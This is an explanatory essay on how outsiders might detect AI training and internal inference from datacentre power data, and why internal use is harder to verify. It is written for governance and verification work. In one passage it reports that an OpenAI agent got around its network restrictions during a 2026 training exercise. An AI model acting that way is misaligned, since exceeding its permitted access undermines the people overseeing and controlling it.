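# Why internal AI inference is harder for outsiders to detect than frontier training runs

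## Training, inference, and what an outsider is trying to learn

Internal AI inference is when an AI developer runs its own trained models for its own work. This includes coding assistants for its engineers, software agents that run experiments, tests of new models, and generating text to train the next model. The developer also trains new models and usually runs models for paying customers, all on similar machines in similar buildings. Researchers have proposed several ways to recognise a large training run from outside the company. Internal inference is harder to detect because of how the two computations work and what outsiders can measure.

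### The two workloads

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training changes the weights, and inference uses them unchanged to produce output. Both run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

A training run is one job in which many accelerators together adjust a model's weights. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, put the scale at hundreds or thousands of accelerators working for weeks or months, through thousands or millions of updates. In each update, the accelerators process a batch of examples, calculate how to change the weights to reduce the model's error, and exchange the results so that the whole cluster continues from the same new weights. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*,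 describe this as a cycle, repeating about once a second, of heavy computation at high power followed by communication at lower power. No step can finish until the slowest chip does, so thousands of machines run through the cycle in sync.

During inference, a model processes the prompt in each request in a short burst of heavy computation, then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Serving software handles many requests together, adding new ones and dropping finished ones at every step. A replica is one complete running copy of a model, and it may occupy a single accelerator or many. A developer with heavy demand runs many replicas side by side. Because the weights stay fixed, the replicas have no updates to exchange and don't have to wait for one another. Shavit notes that inference can also use much slower links between chips than training can.

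Internal use means inference that a developer runs for its own staff, agents and research, and customer serving means inference for people and firms outside. The governance literature uses a related term, "internal deployment", which Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. Internal use depends on who the inference is for rather than who can access the model, so it also covers requests from the developer's own engineers to a model that anyone can buy.

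Much of this work is now AI research. In a September 2026 account of its research, OpenAI lists the steps between an idea and a better model: designing the improvement, writing evaluations and test infrastructure, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour, and adding what works to a main training run. Models can do parts of each step. Agents working for OpenAI's researchers also start subagents, which OpenAI includes in its count of agents, so one employee's request can lead to a good deal of inference.

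Training and inference partly overlap. In reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, the model has to generate output before anything can score it, so part of the training job is itself inference. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, reports that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, said the company's models are now more or less constantly in training, whereas the company used to stop at a certain point. If that is right, a "training run" has a less definite end than the term suggests. Changing weights is still different from using them, but a single site may do both on the same day.

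### Three questions

An outsider who looks at a developer's computing can ask three things, each harder to answer than the one before:

1. Is there a large AI site here?
2. Is the site training a model or running models?
3. If it is running models, for whom?

An outsider trying to detect a training run has to find the site and recognise the kind of job. Detecting internal use also requires learning whose requests the machines are answering, which the proposed measurements mostly cannot show. If an employee and a customer send the same prompt to the same model, the accelerators do the same arithmetic, draw the same power and give off the same heat.

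Recent measurement research has focused on distinguishing training from inference, with good results under limited conditions. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a power probe on a single Nvidia H200 accelerator and sorted its activity into training, inference and non-AI computation with 97 per cent accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power readings for a whole data centre and detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, when the operator did not try to hide them. Because these results come from one chip and a simulation, they don't show how well the methods would work at a real site. Even if both methods worked perfectly, they would not identify who was using the inference. Gargiulo and Kulp put all inference in one class. Kimpson and colleagues test whether a site is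 training or running the inference it declared, and internal use would fit the second description as well as serving customers does.

Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and look alike from outside. A rule on training can ignore this difference in purpose and apply to every run above a certain size, so an inspector needs only to find the run and measure it. A rule on internal use has to distinguish between users, because the user is what makes the use internal. A government could limit all inference above some size, but that would also limit inference for customers.

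### Three outsiders

How far someone gets with these questions depends on what they can look at, and it helps to keep three positions apart.

Anyone can collect satellite and aerial imagery, planning and environmental permits, and company filings without the developer's consent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check one another's compliance, lists satellite images and open-source information among the less robust mechanisms that can supplement stronger ones.

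An authority with legal powers can compel the developer's suppliers to hand over records, such as an electricity utility's consumption data or a chip company's sales. It still sees the developer from the outside, but it has better figures and doesn't depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

Kimpson and colleagues consider an inspector with a meter at the site. Their verifier has a single series of power readings from an instrument that the operator does not control and that someone could clamp onto an input cable. They expect a realistic agreement to allow rack-level or facility-level meters that take around ten readings a second, but rarely probes on individual chips.

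None of the three can read the developer's logs or question its staff. Someone who can may well learn who the models are running for, but that answer rests on the company's records and people rather than on an outside measurement.

### Why it matters whether anyone can tell

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions during a training exercise. OpenAI then said that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and tested the system further, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. It resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Both reports rest on OpenAI's own account, as does the news of an earlier two-week pause in reinforcement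 learning on models intended for release, which OpenAI announced in August. That is no reason to disbelieve the company, but a stricter arrangement would need outside verification. An order to stop internal use, or a promise between competitors to do so, does little good if nobody outside can tell whether the company kept it. A developer that complies loses research time, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that secretly carries on. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust that others are doing the same.

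Detecting internal inference matters because unreleased models may be at least as capable as public ones and may cause harm even if they stay in-house. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, predicts that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones. That claim is secondhand and rests on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check the size of the gap. Anthropic did tell Axios on the record that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

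Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the European Union's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) find in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. They want developers to disclose these models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Outsiders would still need a way to check what developers disclose.

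### Why monitoring began with training

Shavit's paper proposed an early, detailed plan for checking compliance with AI rules by monitoring computing hardware, and it covers only training. Firmware on each accelerator would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. Developers would keep a record of each training run that lets an inspector confirm the run produced those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips.

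Larger training runs are easier to detect because they leave traces on more chips. If a forbidden run leaves traces on a share *q* of a developer's chips, and an inspector examines *s* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one trace is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*. With traces on a tenth of the chips, 22 inspections give a 90 per cent chance. With traces on a thousandth, it takes about 2,300. Shavit's estimates, which also account for how rarely the chips save a fingerprint, show the same pattern. If a developer owned 100,000 chips, an inspector would need about 24,300 samples a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), but only 60 to catch a run about 400 times larger.

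Shavit gives two reasons for leaving out the use of trained models. First, once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, so control has to come when the model is made. Second, enforcing rules on use at the chip level would mean policing private citizens' computers, which he calls highly unacceptable. Both reasons made sense for the problem he was addressing, but they carry much less weight for a developer that runs its best models on thousands of accelerators in its own or rented data centres, since this doesn't involve private citizens' computers. The obstacle in that case is the lack of information about users.

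Snapshots of a chip's weights would establish internal use only in some cases. In a footnote, Shavit suggests that chips doing inference could also save fingerprints of their weights, which would identify the model. If the developer had given nobody outside access to that model, the fingerprint would be enough to establish internal use. For a model on general sale, it would show only that the chip was running a product, and sampling more chips would give the same result.

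The field has since widened, and Baker and colleagues cover deployment as well as development when either occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide the task into checking that a developer's declared uses are as described and checking that it has no undeclared uses. A developer can truthfully declare internal use as "inference", so it can pass both checks with any amount of internal use unless the declaration also names the users and independent evidence confirms the names.

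### An example fleet

A hypothetical developer helps illustrate the difference with numbers. Its fleet has 1,000 megawatts (MW) of computing load, spread over ten sites of 100 MW each. Kimpson and colleagues model one accelerator board at 850 watts of peak power plus 250 watts of constant overhead. At that rate, the fleet would hold roughly 900,000 accelerators.

Suppose the developer gives a tenth of this fleet, 100 MW, to one training run. The accelerators in the run have to exchange results at every step, so the simplest arrangement is for the run to fill a single site. An inspector who can tell training from inference at that site has found the run and can infer its size from the size of the site.

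Suppose the same 100 MW goes to internal inference instead. The developer can place 10 MW of it at each of the ten sites, beside 90 MW of customer serving. An instrument that distinguishes training from inference would correctly indicate inference at every site, but the inspector would still not know whether internal inference came to 100 MW, 300 MW or nothing.

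## What a training run does to a site's electricity demand

### One iteration

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, divides the computing part of each training iteration into two passes. In the forward pass, each accelerator runs its share of the batch through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to calculate gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each weight needs. Both passes involve heavy arithmetic, and the accelerator draws close to its rated power. The accelerators then exchange gradients. During the exchange, most of their arithmetic units sit unused, and an accelerator's power can fall almost to its idle level.

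Waiting for the slowest chip also affects power use. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect at a 150 MW Meta data centre with about 83,000 accelerators. If the power system throttles one chip in a large job, the whole job slows to that chip's pace, and the other chips draw less power while they wait. Power peaks on different racks are only a few milliseconds apart in a cycle of about a second.

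The swing in power comes mostly from this waiting. When Kimpson and colleagues ran training on a single A100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, its power varied by only a few watts around 370, or about 0.4 per cent, because it had no other chips to exchange gradients with. In a large cluster, an H100's power drops by 80 per cent almost at once when communication begins, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for training racks. The chips' power rises and falls together, so a job with ten times as many chips has a swing ten times as large. If each chip's power varied independently, most of the rises and falls would cancel out.

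### The Ko and Zhu model

Much of the research on detecting training from power data relies on simulation. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models the training cycle to study whether AI data centres could set off oscillations across a power grid. Kimpson and colleagues use that model to generate their simulated training runs.

In the model, each main training run completes 0.5 to 1.5 iterations per second. Computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each iteration, and power falls by about 30 per cent on average during the exchange. Fine-tuning, a shorter kind of training that adapts an existing model to a particular task, runs at 0.3 to 0.7 iterations per second, and its power falls by about 80 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues also make the main run's rate drift slowly, because overheating chips or congested network links can slow a real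 run by tens of per cent for anything from tens of seconds to hours.

In the example fleet, a 100 MW site holds about 91,000 accelerators, each with a peak power of 850 watts. A 30 per cent drop from that peak would cut each accelerator's power by 255 watts, or about 23 MW across the site. If one run filled the site, the site's load would fall from 100 MW to about 77 MW and climb back roughly once a second. With the 80 per cent drop in *EasyRider*, the swing would be about 62 MW.

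Ko and Zhu took these values from published work. The cadence comes from grid-disturbance reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz, the computing share from studies of GPU behaviour, and the 30 per cent drop from earlier power research. They had no public measurements from the newest facilities to check their result against. Kimpson and colleagues' simulated profiles agree in general shape with public power traces and data-centre engineers' accounts, but they note that they couldn't test the match quantitatively because facility-scale measurements are proprietary.

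Choukse and colleagues publish a power trace from H100 racks in a large production job. Most of the fluctuation lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, a range that includes the model's band but is much wider. They also say that the drops can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. The depth of the drops is uncertain too, with figures as far apart as 30 and 80 per cent. Part of that gap may come from software that shortens the idle period by letting chips compute and communicate at the same time. A one-second cycle with a 30 per cent drop is a reasonable working assumption, but an individual run could look quite different.

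### Weeks of load and sudden steps

Averaged over minutes or hours, the load stays high and fairly flat for the weeks or months of a run. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a server with eight H100s at one-minute intervals. It drew 1.86 kW when idle and a median of 7.92 kW while training a model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, with a maximum of 8.42 kW. The figures give an idea of how much demand changes when a run starts or stops, but one server can't show how thousands behave together, and one-minute readings are too infrequent to show the cycle.

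Choukse and colleagues say that a single training job can span more than 100,000 GPUs. At the rates Latif and colleagues measured, 100,000 H100s would draw about 99 MW in training and 23 MW when idle. Starting the job would add roughly 76 MW to the site's demand, and stopping it would remove the same amount. These figures don't include cooling or the network between servers.

The load also drops during the run. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the training state that lets them resume after a fault, and the accelerators do little computing during the save. A hardware failure can idle the entire cluster, since the working chips can't continue without the failed one. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) lists checkpoints, failures, start-up and shutdown among the events that move power between peak and idle. An operator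 with other work waiting could run it during the longer gaps, and the site's load would then fall less.

These steps will grow if training runs do. Meta's 150 MW data centre is part of a planned 1,000 MW cluster, and Ko and Zhu cite a forecast that a single frontier run could draw 4,000 to 16,000 MW by 2030. If demand varied in the same proportion as at the example site, a 4,000 MW run would swing by more than 900 MW in every iteration without smoothing. However, a developer would probably spread a run that large over several sites.

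### What grid operators have reported

Grid operators have already seen large computing loads behave this way. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about such loads. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it issued the alert because it had seen customers suddenly cut large loads and had seen "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", which leave grid operators almost no time to respond.

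A NERC white paper describes instantaneous swings of hundreds of megawatts during training as a "high likelihood, high impact" risk, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. Julia Matevosyan, chief engineer at the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), also says that a training cluster can drop hundreds of megawatts in an instant, and she compares the effect on the grid to losing a large generator. Choukse and colleagues compare training to a 2019 event in which a faulty generating unit in Florida drove oscillations through the grid with a force of about 200 MW. They expect that the synchronised part of a large training job could be much bigger.

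None of these statements identifies a particular training run. NERC's alert covers AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres together, so it is weak evidence about training alone. The operators' papers are more direct evidence, because Microsoft and Meta engineers know what their machines were doing when their power demand swung. Both companies also had reason to measure the problem because they had to fix it.

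A sudden fall in demand can have causes other than the end of a run. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that on 22 July 2026, a fault on a transmission line led many data centres in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power, taking about 3,000 MW of load off the grid. A grid operator can recognise this kind of event because many sites drop at once, just after a fault. Someone watching only one site's load could easily mistake the drop for the end of a run.

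Grid planners can also learn about training more simply, by asking sites about their plans. In its alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC wants planners to collect each site's maximum ramp rate (how fast its load can rise or fall) and its intended use, such as conventional computing, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining. Sites with mixed uses may have to give percentages. NERC also wants planners to review a site again if its owner converts it to a significantly different use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

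An authority with access to these records might therefore learn, without measuring anything, that a site trains models. But it would be relying on the owner's description, and the alert doesn't legally require grid companies to carry out the actions. NERC's categories also don't separate internal use from serving customers.

### Smoothing the load

Grid companies can limit how fast a site's demand changes, how far it moves over short periods, and how strongly it oscillates. Choukse and colleagues say the limits on oscillation typically cover 0.1 to 20 Hz, a range that includes the whole training cadence in Ko and Zhu's model. NVIDIA notes that power stations can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Operators therefore have good reason to smooth their training load even if they have nothing to hide, and smoothing removes some of what an outsider could measure.

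One method is to give the accelerators filler work during the exchange, which uses extra electricity. Meta's software runs throwaway arithmetic that can draw nearly 800 watts per accelerator, and it reduces this work when the training job needs the chip. Ardestani and colleagues found that it completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a very large cluster, while slowing the job by less than 3 per cent. Microsoft's version, Firefly, slowed the main job by less than 5 per cent but also tied up many of the servers' ordinary processors.

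NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators have built-in power smoothing. An operator can set a minimum power level and limit how fast power rises and falls, and the chip can hold that minimum for a while after work stops. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90 per cent of rated power on their training trace, the job used 10.5 per cent more energy. The chip's power could still range from 90 to 110 per cent of its rating, because short peaks exceed the rated level, so a 100 MW job could not meet a 10 MW limit on swings with this feature alone.

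Batteries and capacitors avoid most of the waste. They charge while the accelerators exchange gradients and discharge while the accelerators compute, so the grid supplies a steadier load. *EasyRider* puts storage in the rack and spreads changes that take milliseconds over 30 seconds or more. A data centre's ordinary backup batteries aren't meant for this constant use, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), so a site needs dedicated ones. Capacitors designed for rapid cycling wear much less, but they hold too little energy to cover minutes of demand (*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, 2026). Covering the ramps at the start and end of a large run would take a lot of storage that is rarely used. Choukse and colleagues therefore suggest storage for the regular cycle and controls on the chips for the large ramps.

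An operator can also smooth demand by choosing when jobs start. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying launches by a few seconds so that the swings in power demand from several jobs partly cancel. This needs no new storage, but it does little at a site filled by one frontier run, because no other large job is there to offset that run's swings.

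Smoothing mainly hides the one-second cycle. It can also turn sudden steps into gentler ramps, but it can't hide weeks of high demand. Filler work and power floors raise the average. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a large enough energy store could erase the cycle from a facility meter's readings. An inspector could respond by putting a meter between the store and the accelerators, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in step with the training cycle. If the storage is inside the racks, the inspector needs access much closer to the chips.

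### How easy training is to see

Outsiders can more easily notice a large training run's electricity demand than establish that training is causing it. Aluminium smelters, chip plants and cryptocurrency mines can also run at high load around the clock. ESIG's *Introduction to the Large Loads Task Force, Data Needs, and Flexibility* (2026) groups data centres with oil and gas operations, energy-intensive manufacturing and hydrogen production as a new class of electricity customers that often draw hundreds of megawatts or more. A data centre that only serves customers can also sustain a high load for weeks.

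*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats high electricity consumption, like the building itself, as a physical sign of a data centre, but says smaller facilities are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. A monthly electricity bill could therefore help an outsider find a large AI site, but it would not show that the site was training a model.

The one-second cycle is much better evidence, since a smelter's operators have no reason to change its demand by a quarter every second, but it isn't proof. Kimpson and colleagues found that the A100's own power-management system produced an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, and other repetitive computing can resemble training more closely. In a big cluster, oscillations from the power management of separate chips should largely cancel out, while those from a synchronous run add up, so power management should be less likely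 to be mistaken for training at the scale of a frontier run.

Changes in how developers train models could weaken the cycle at its source. Choukse and colleagues urge designers to explore less synchronised training because it would put less strain on the grid. Methods that let accelerators update without waiting for one another exist, but they have tended to make models less accurate or training less reliable. For now, those drawbacks give developers a reason to keep their chips synchronised. If better methods remove them, a large run could become harder to recognise even if nobody is trying to hide it.

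## Why inference draws power without a common rhythm

### From one request to a busy server

A model answers a request in two phases, reading the prompt (prefill) and then writing the answer (decode). Prefill draws high power because the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. *The Cost of Context* (2026), a study of how prompt length affects energy use, reports that during decode the chip spends most of its time loading the model's weights and the stored results for earlier tokens from memory. Decode therefore draws less power than prefill but runs for many more steps.

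*From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts power draw at 80 to 90 per cent of a chip's rated power during prefill and 40 to 60 per cent during decode. In an *AIMeter* (2025) experiment on a single NVIDIA A800 running a small language model, with a 15-second pause between the two stages, power peaked nearly 90 watts higher in prefill than in decode.

On a lightly loaded server, individual requests are visible in the power readings. When Wilkins and colleagues sent an H100 server about one request every four seconds, power jumped when a request arrived, levelled off while the model wrote its answer, and dropped when the answer was complete. These changes had no regular rhythm because their timing depended on when requests arrived and how long the answers were.

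Even these steps blur on a busy server, because continuous batching keeps changing which requests the chip processes together. Some requests are in prefill while others are in decode, and the chip's power depends on the mixture. Wilkins and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their readings and typically needed eight to twelve power levels to describe a server, rather than one each for idle, prefill and decode. Under heavy load, power stayed near its maximum and dipped when the queue emptied.

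During decode, the server repeatedly produces one token for each active request. Kimpson and colleagues argue that this repetition doesn't give the power draw a fixed frequency, because the batch changes each time. Many current models make the draw more irregular by sending each token through only some parts of the network, so the work in a step also depends on what people are asking. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues represent decode as noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz. That range includes the training cadence of around one per second, so inference power also fluctuates at that rate, along with many others. They based this model on how serving software works and haven't checked it against measured power.

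The chips within one replica run in sync because they share the work on each token. Separate replicas don't share this work, so a long prompt raises the power draw of only the replica that receives it.

### Adding up the swings

The power swing of a synchronous training run grows in proportion to its number of chips. The swings of independent inference replicas partly cancel, so their total grows more slowly. If each of *M* replicas has a root mean square (RMS) swing of *s*, meaning its load is typically about *s* away from its average, the total has an RMS swing of *s* × √*M*, because the squares of independent variations add. Ten times as many replicas therefore produce a swing only about three times as large, which is a smaller share of the site's load.

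A site with 50,000 accelerators drawing 1 kW each has a load of 50 MW. If they all work on one training run and their power falls by 30 per cent while they exchange gradients, the site's load falls by 15 MW in each cycle. If they spend 65 per cent of the cycle at high power, the RMS swing is 15 × √(0.65 × 0.35), or about 7 MW.

Suppose the same accelerators run inference in replicas of 64 chips. The site has room for 781 replicas of 64 kW each. If each replica's power varies independently by 40 per cent RMS, or 25.6 kW, the site's total power varies by 25.6 × √781 kW, or about 0.7 MW. That is a tenth of the training figure, even though each replica varies proportionally more than a chip in the training run. If all the replicas rose and fell together, the site's power would vary by 20 MW.

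Training also concentrates most of its 7 MW swing near a single frequency, with smaller amounts at multiples of it. If the 0.7 MW swing from inference is spread evenly between 0.1 and 4 Hz, each 0.1 Hz band contains only about 0.11 MW. Someone looking for a regular cycle would therefore find a much greater contrast between training and inference than the ten-to-one ratio of their total swings.

Kimpson and colleagues assumed the 40 per cent figure for their simulation, and they deliberately chose values that would make inference hard to tell from training. They also modelled all of a site's inference as a single replica, which removes the cancellation between replicas. Power draw at a real site with hundreds of replicas should fluctuate much less than in their simulation.

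The variation in the site's total power also depends on replica size. With 512 chips in each replica, the site would have only about 98 replicas, and the same 40 per cent variation in each would make the total vary by about 2 MW. Developers that serve very large models across many chips will get less cancellation between replicas than those serving small models.

The calculation depends most on the replicas being independent. If any two replicas have a correlation of *r*, the total swing becomes *s* × √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1)*r*). A correlation of just 0.01 would triple the swing at the example site to 2.1 MW, and a correlation of 0.1 would raise it to 6.4 MW, close to the training figure. Wilkins and colleagues note that requests in real services arrive in correlated bursts and that software agents could make this worse, because one finished request can trigger several more. Internal agents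 could be especially prone to this if one researcher's instruction starts thousands of them at once. But each burst raises the load only once. To resemble training, the bursts would have to recur about every second, and nothing in ordinary agent work makes them do that.

### What people have measured

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded the power drawn by training and inference at a US national laboratory ten times a second. Each server had four H100s and a rated power of 3.52 kW. They fine-tuned a language model on two to 16 servers and trained an image generator on one to 16. For both jobs, the standard deviation of the power (its RMS variation around the average) grew in direct proportion to the number of servers. With 16 servers, the image-generator job ranged between about 12 and 48 kW. These figures include slow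 changes, such as pauses to test the model, as well as the cycle of each training step. The results support the rule for synchronised chips, but only up to 64 chips.

Vercellino and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on one server and sent it coding and conversation prompts at different rates. Average power rose with the prompt rate up to about 25 prompts a second, then levelled off near 2.8 kW, with occasional sudden drops. The power draw of a server that spends most of its time at this ceiling can't vary much, so 40 per cent is probably too high for a busy server.

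This test used only one server, so it can't show whether power fluctuations cancel out across servers. To examine that, Wilkins and colleagues used power measurements from individual servers to simulate a hall of 240 servers, each with eight A100s, handling a day of coding requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The standard deviation of power was 58 per cent of the average for a single server, but 13 per cent for the whole site.

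If the servers had been fully independent, the site's figure would have been 58 divided by √240, or about 4 per cent. The difference is probably due to all the servers being busier in the afternoon than at night. This daily cycle made up most of the variation that remained across the whole site. The fast fluctuations had largely cancelled, but Wilkins and colleagues had given the servers randomly shifted request streams to make that happen, so their result illustrates the square-root rule more than it tests it.

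Some evidence from working data centres also suggests that inference servers peak at different times. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study by Patel and colleagues of AI clusters in the cloud, which compared peak demand with the power the operator had set aside. Training clusters left only about 3 per cent of that power unused at their peaks, because their chips peaked together. Inference clusters left about 21 per cent unused, even though individual servers had high peaks.

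### Night and day

Customer demand follows a 24-hour cycle. In Wilkins and colleagues' simulated hall, power peaked at 0.75 MW during an afternoon surge in coding requests and fell towards its idle level overnight. It averaged 0.63 MW, and its fastest change was 0.11 MW in 15 minutes. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1 MW inference site using Azure's request patterns and found that load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends.

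A developer's internal agents can work through the night, but whether they flatten this cycle depends on how the developer schedules them. Suppose customer serving at one of the example fleet's 100 MW sites rises from 40 MW before dawn to 90 MW in the afternoon. Internal agents drawing a constant 10 MW would raise the range to 50–100 MW, leaving the daily swing at 50 MW. If the developer instead let agents use whatever capacity customers left free, the site would draw 100 MW all day.

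Vercellino and colleagues' simulation gives some support for the second possibility. At 40 per cent average utilisation, the site's peak load was about twice its average. At 80 per cent, the ratio fell to 1.21 and the daily pattern faded. To reach 80 per cent, they added requests with the same daily pattern until the servers were full during busy hours, and about 15 per cent of requests went unanswered. Internal agents could fill a site without turning customers away, since much of their work can wait. The simulation didn't include internal agents, though, so it is only indirect evidence.

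Internal use may also follow office hours. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 10 MW site running training and fine-tuning jobs, with submission times based on records from Shanghai AI Lab. Load tended to rise after 8 a.m. and peak after 4 p.m., presumably because people start jobs during the workday. Those records date from 2023, before agents did much of this research, so the pattern may be weaker now. Even so, engineers who ask for coding help during the day would add to the afternoon peak rather than to overnight load.

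An outsider therefore can't infer much about internal use from how a site's power draw varies over the day. Agents running overnight would produce a flat load, but so would customers in several time zones or discounted batch jobs. A strong daily cycle suggests that a site has many human users, but they could be customers or staff.

### Training that looks like inference

During reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, called rollouts, and the trainer then uses their scores to update the weights. Generating rollouts involves the same prefill and decode stages as any other request.

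Rollouts now take up most of the time in this kind of training. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that, with answers limited to 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 91 per cent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 per cent for a coding model. The share passed 95 per cent when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier measurements of roughly 70, 85 and over 90 per cent, and notes that the share is lower when answers are short.

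Training an agent takes even more inference, because the model works through many steps and waits for its tools between them. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software-engineering tasks, rollouts took 81.8 per cent of the running time, even though they had four times as many accelerators as the weight updates.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports energy measurements from the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generating rollouts used 87 per cent of the energy in the training stages specific to that version. The accelerators generating rollouts drew about 600 watts each, while those updating the weights averaged 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting. Morrison and colleagues call the rollout work "functionally identical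 to large-scale inference deployment".

These percentages apply only to reinforcement learning, which took 17 per cent of Olmo 3's computing, not counting the separate generation of artificial training text. Generating that text was also inference, and on Morrison and colleagues' figures it used about a sixth of the project's estimated electricity. Most of the computing still went to other work, including the large early training runs that produce the one-second cycle. Morrison and colleagues expect reinforcement learning's share to grow as models produce longer reasoning and use more tools. Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leading commercial models, so it is a weak guide to how far that share has already grown at the largest companies.

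### How reinforcement learning changes the rhythm

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the simplest arrangement, the whole cluster alternates between generating answers and updating the weights. The update can't start until the longest answer in the batch is complete, so more accelerators sit idle as shorter answers finish, and the cluster's power falls.

*SortedRL* (2026) gives 15 to 20 minutes as the usual length of one rollout stage for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. If that stage takes 20 minutes and makes up 85 per cent of the step, the update takes about three and a half minutes, and the one-second training cycle would be present only for that part of each 23- or 24-minute step. Alternating between rollouts and updates also gives the site's load a new rhythm, but it is more than a thousand times slower than the usual training cadence.

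Power levels within each stage can change as well. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), running 32 H100s at fixed, lower clock speeds reduced power in every stage, while the stages took about as long as before. A developer that adopted these settings to save electricity would also change the power levels that an outsider might be looking for.

Asynchronous designs remove the alternation by having one pool of accelerators generate rollouts at the same time as another updates the weights. But some rollouts then come from slightly outdated weights. *DORA* (2026) gives the usual rule for controlling this. The trainer may use a rollout only if the weights that produced it are at most *K* updates behind the current version, where *K* is a chosen limit.

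Training on older answers could in principle make the model learn less well. In *LlamaRL* (2025), correcting for the answers' age made this effect negligible compared with training on only fresh answers. *Part II* (2025), which describes a system called ROLL Flash, reports higher rollout throughput with no loss in model performance. Both papers present their own systems, so independent tests would be more convincing. But companies seem to find the tradeoff worthwhile, since *PEARL* describes asynchronous reinforcement learning as increasingly common in industry.

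To someone measuring the site's power, the rollout pool now looks like a group of inference replicas that runs for as long as the training does. Suppose the 50 MW site runs one asynchronous job with the four-to-one split from *PEARL*, so that rollouts take 40 MW and weight updates take 10 MW. A 30 per cent dip in the updating pool's power is 3 MW, or about 1.4 MW RMS, compared with 15 MW and 7 MW when the whole site trained in sync. The rollout pool's 625 replicas add about 0.6 MW of irregular variation. The training cycle is still larger than the noise around it, but only a fifth of its former size. If the updating chips wait for rollouts as often as Olmo 3's did, the cycle is also absent about three-quarters of the time.

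An instrument that correctly distinguished training from inference would classify four-fifths of this site as inference, although every accelerator there is part of a training run. An inspector enforcing a limit on training could therefore greatly underestimate the run's size. Someone measuring internal use could overestimate it, because inference at a site may be serving customers, helping the developer's staff or generating rollouts for the next model. A rule would have to say whether generating rollouts counts as training, internal use or both.

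### Inference that looks like training

Some inference could have a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues give two examples: a group of servers that handles only prefill under steady demand, and bulk offline work, such as running a model on a very large set of test questions. In both cases the servers may repeat similar passes through the model, transferring data after each one, much as training alternates between computing and communicating.

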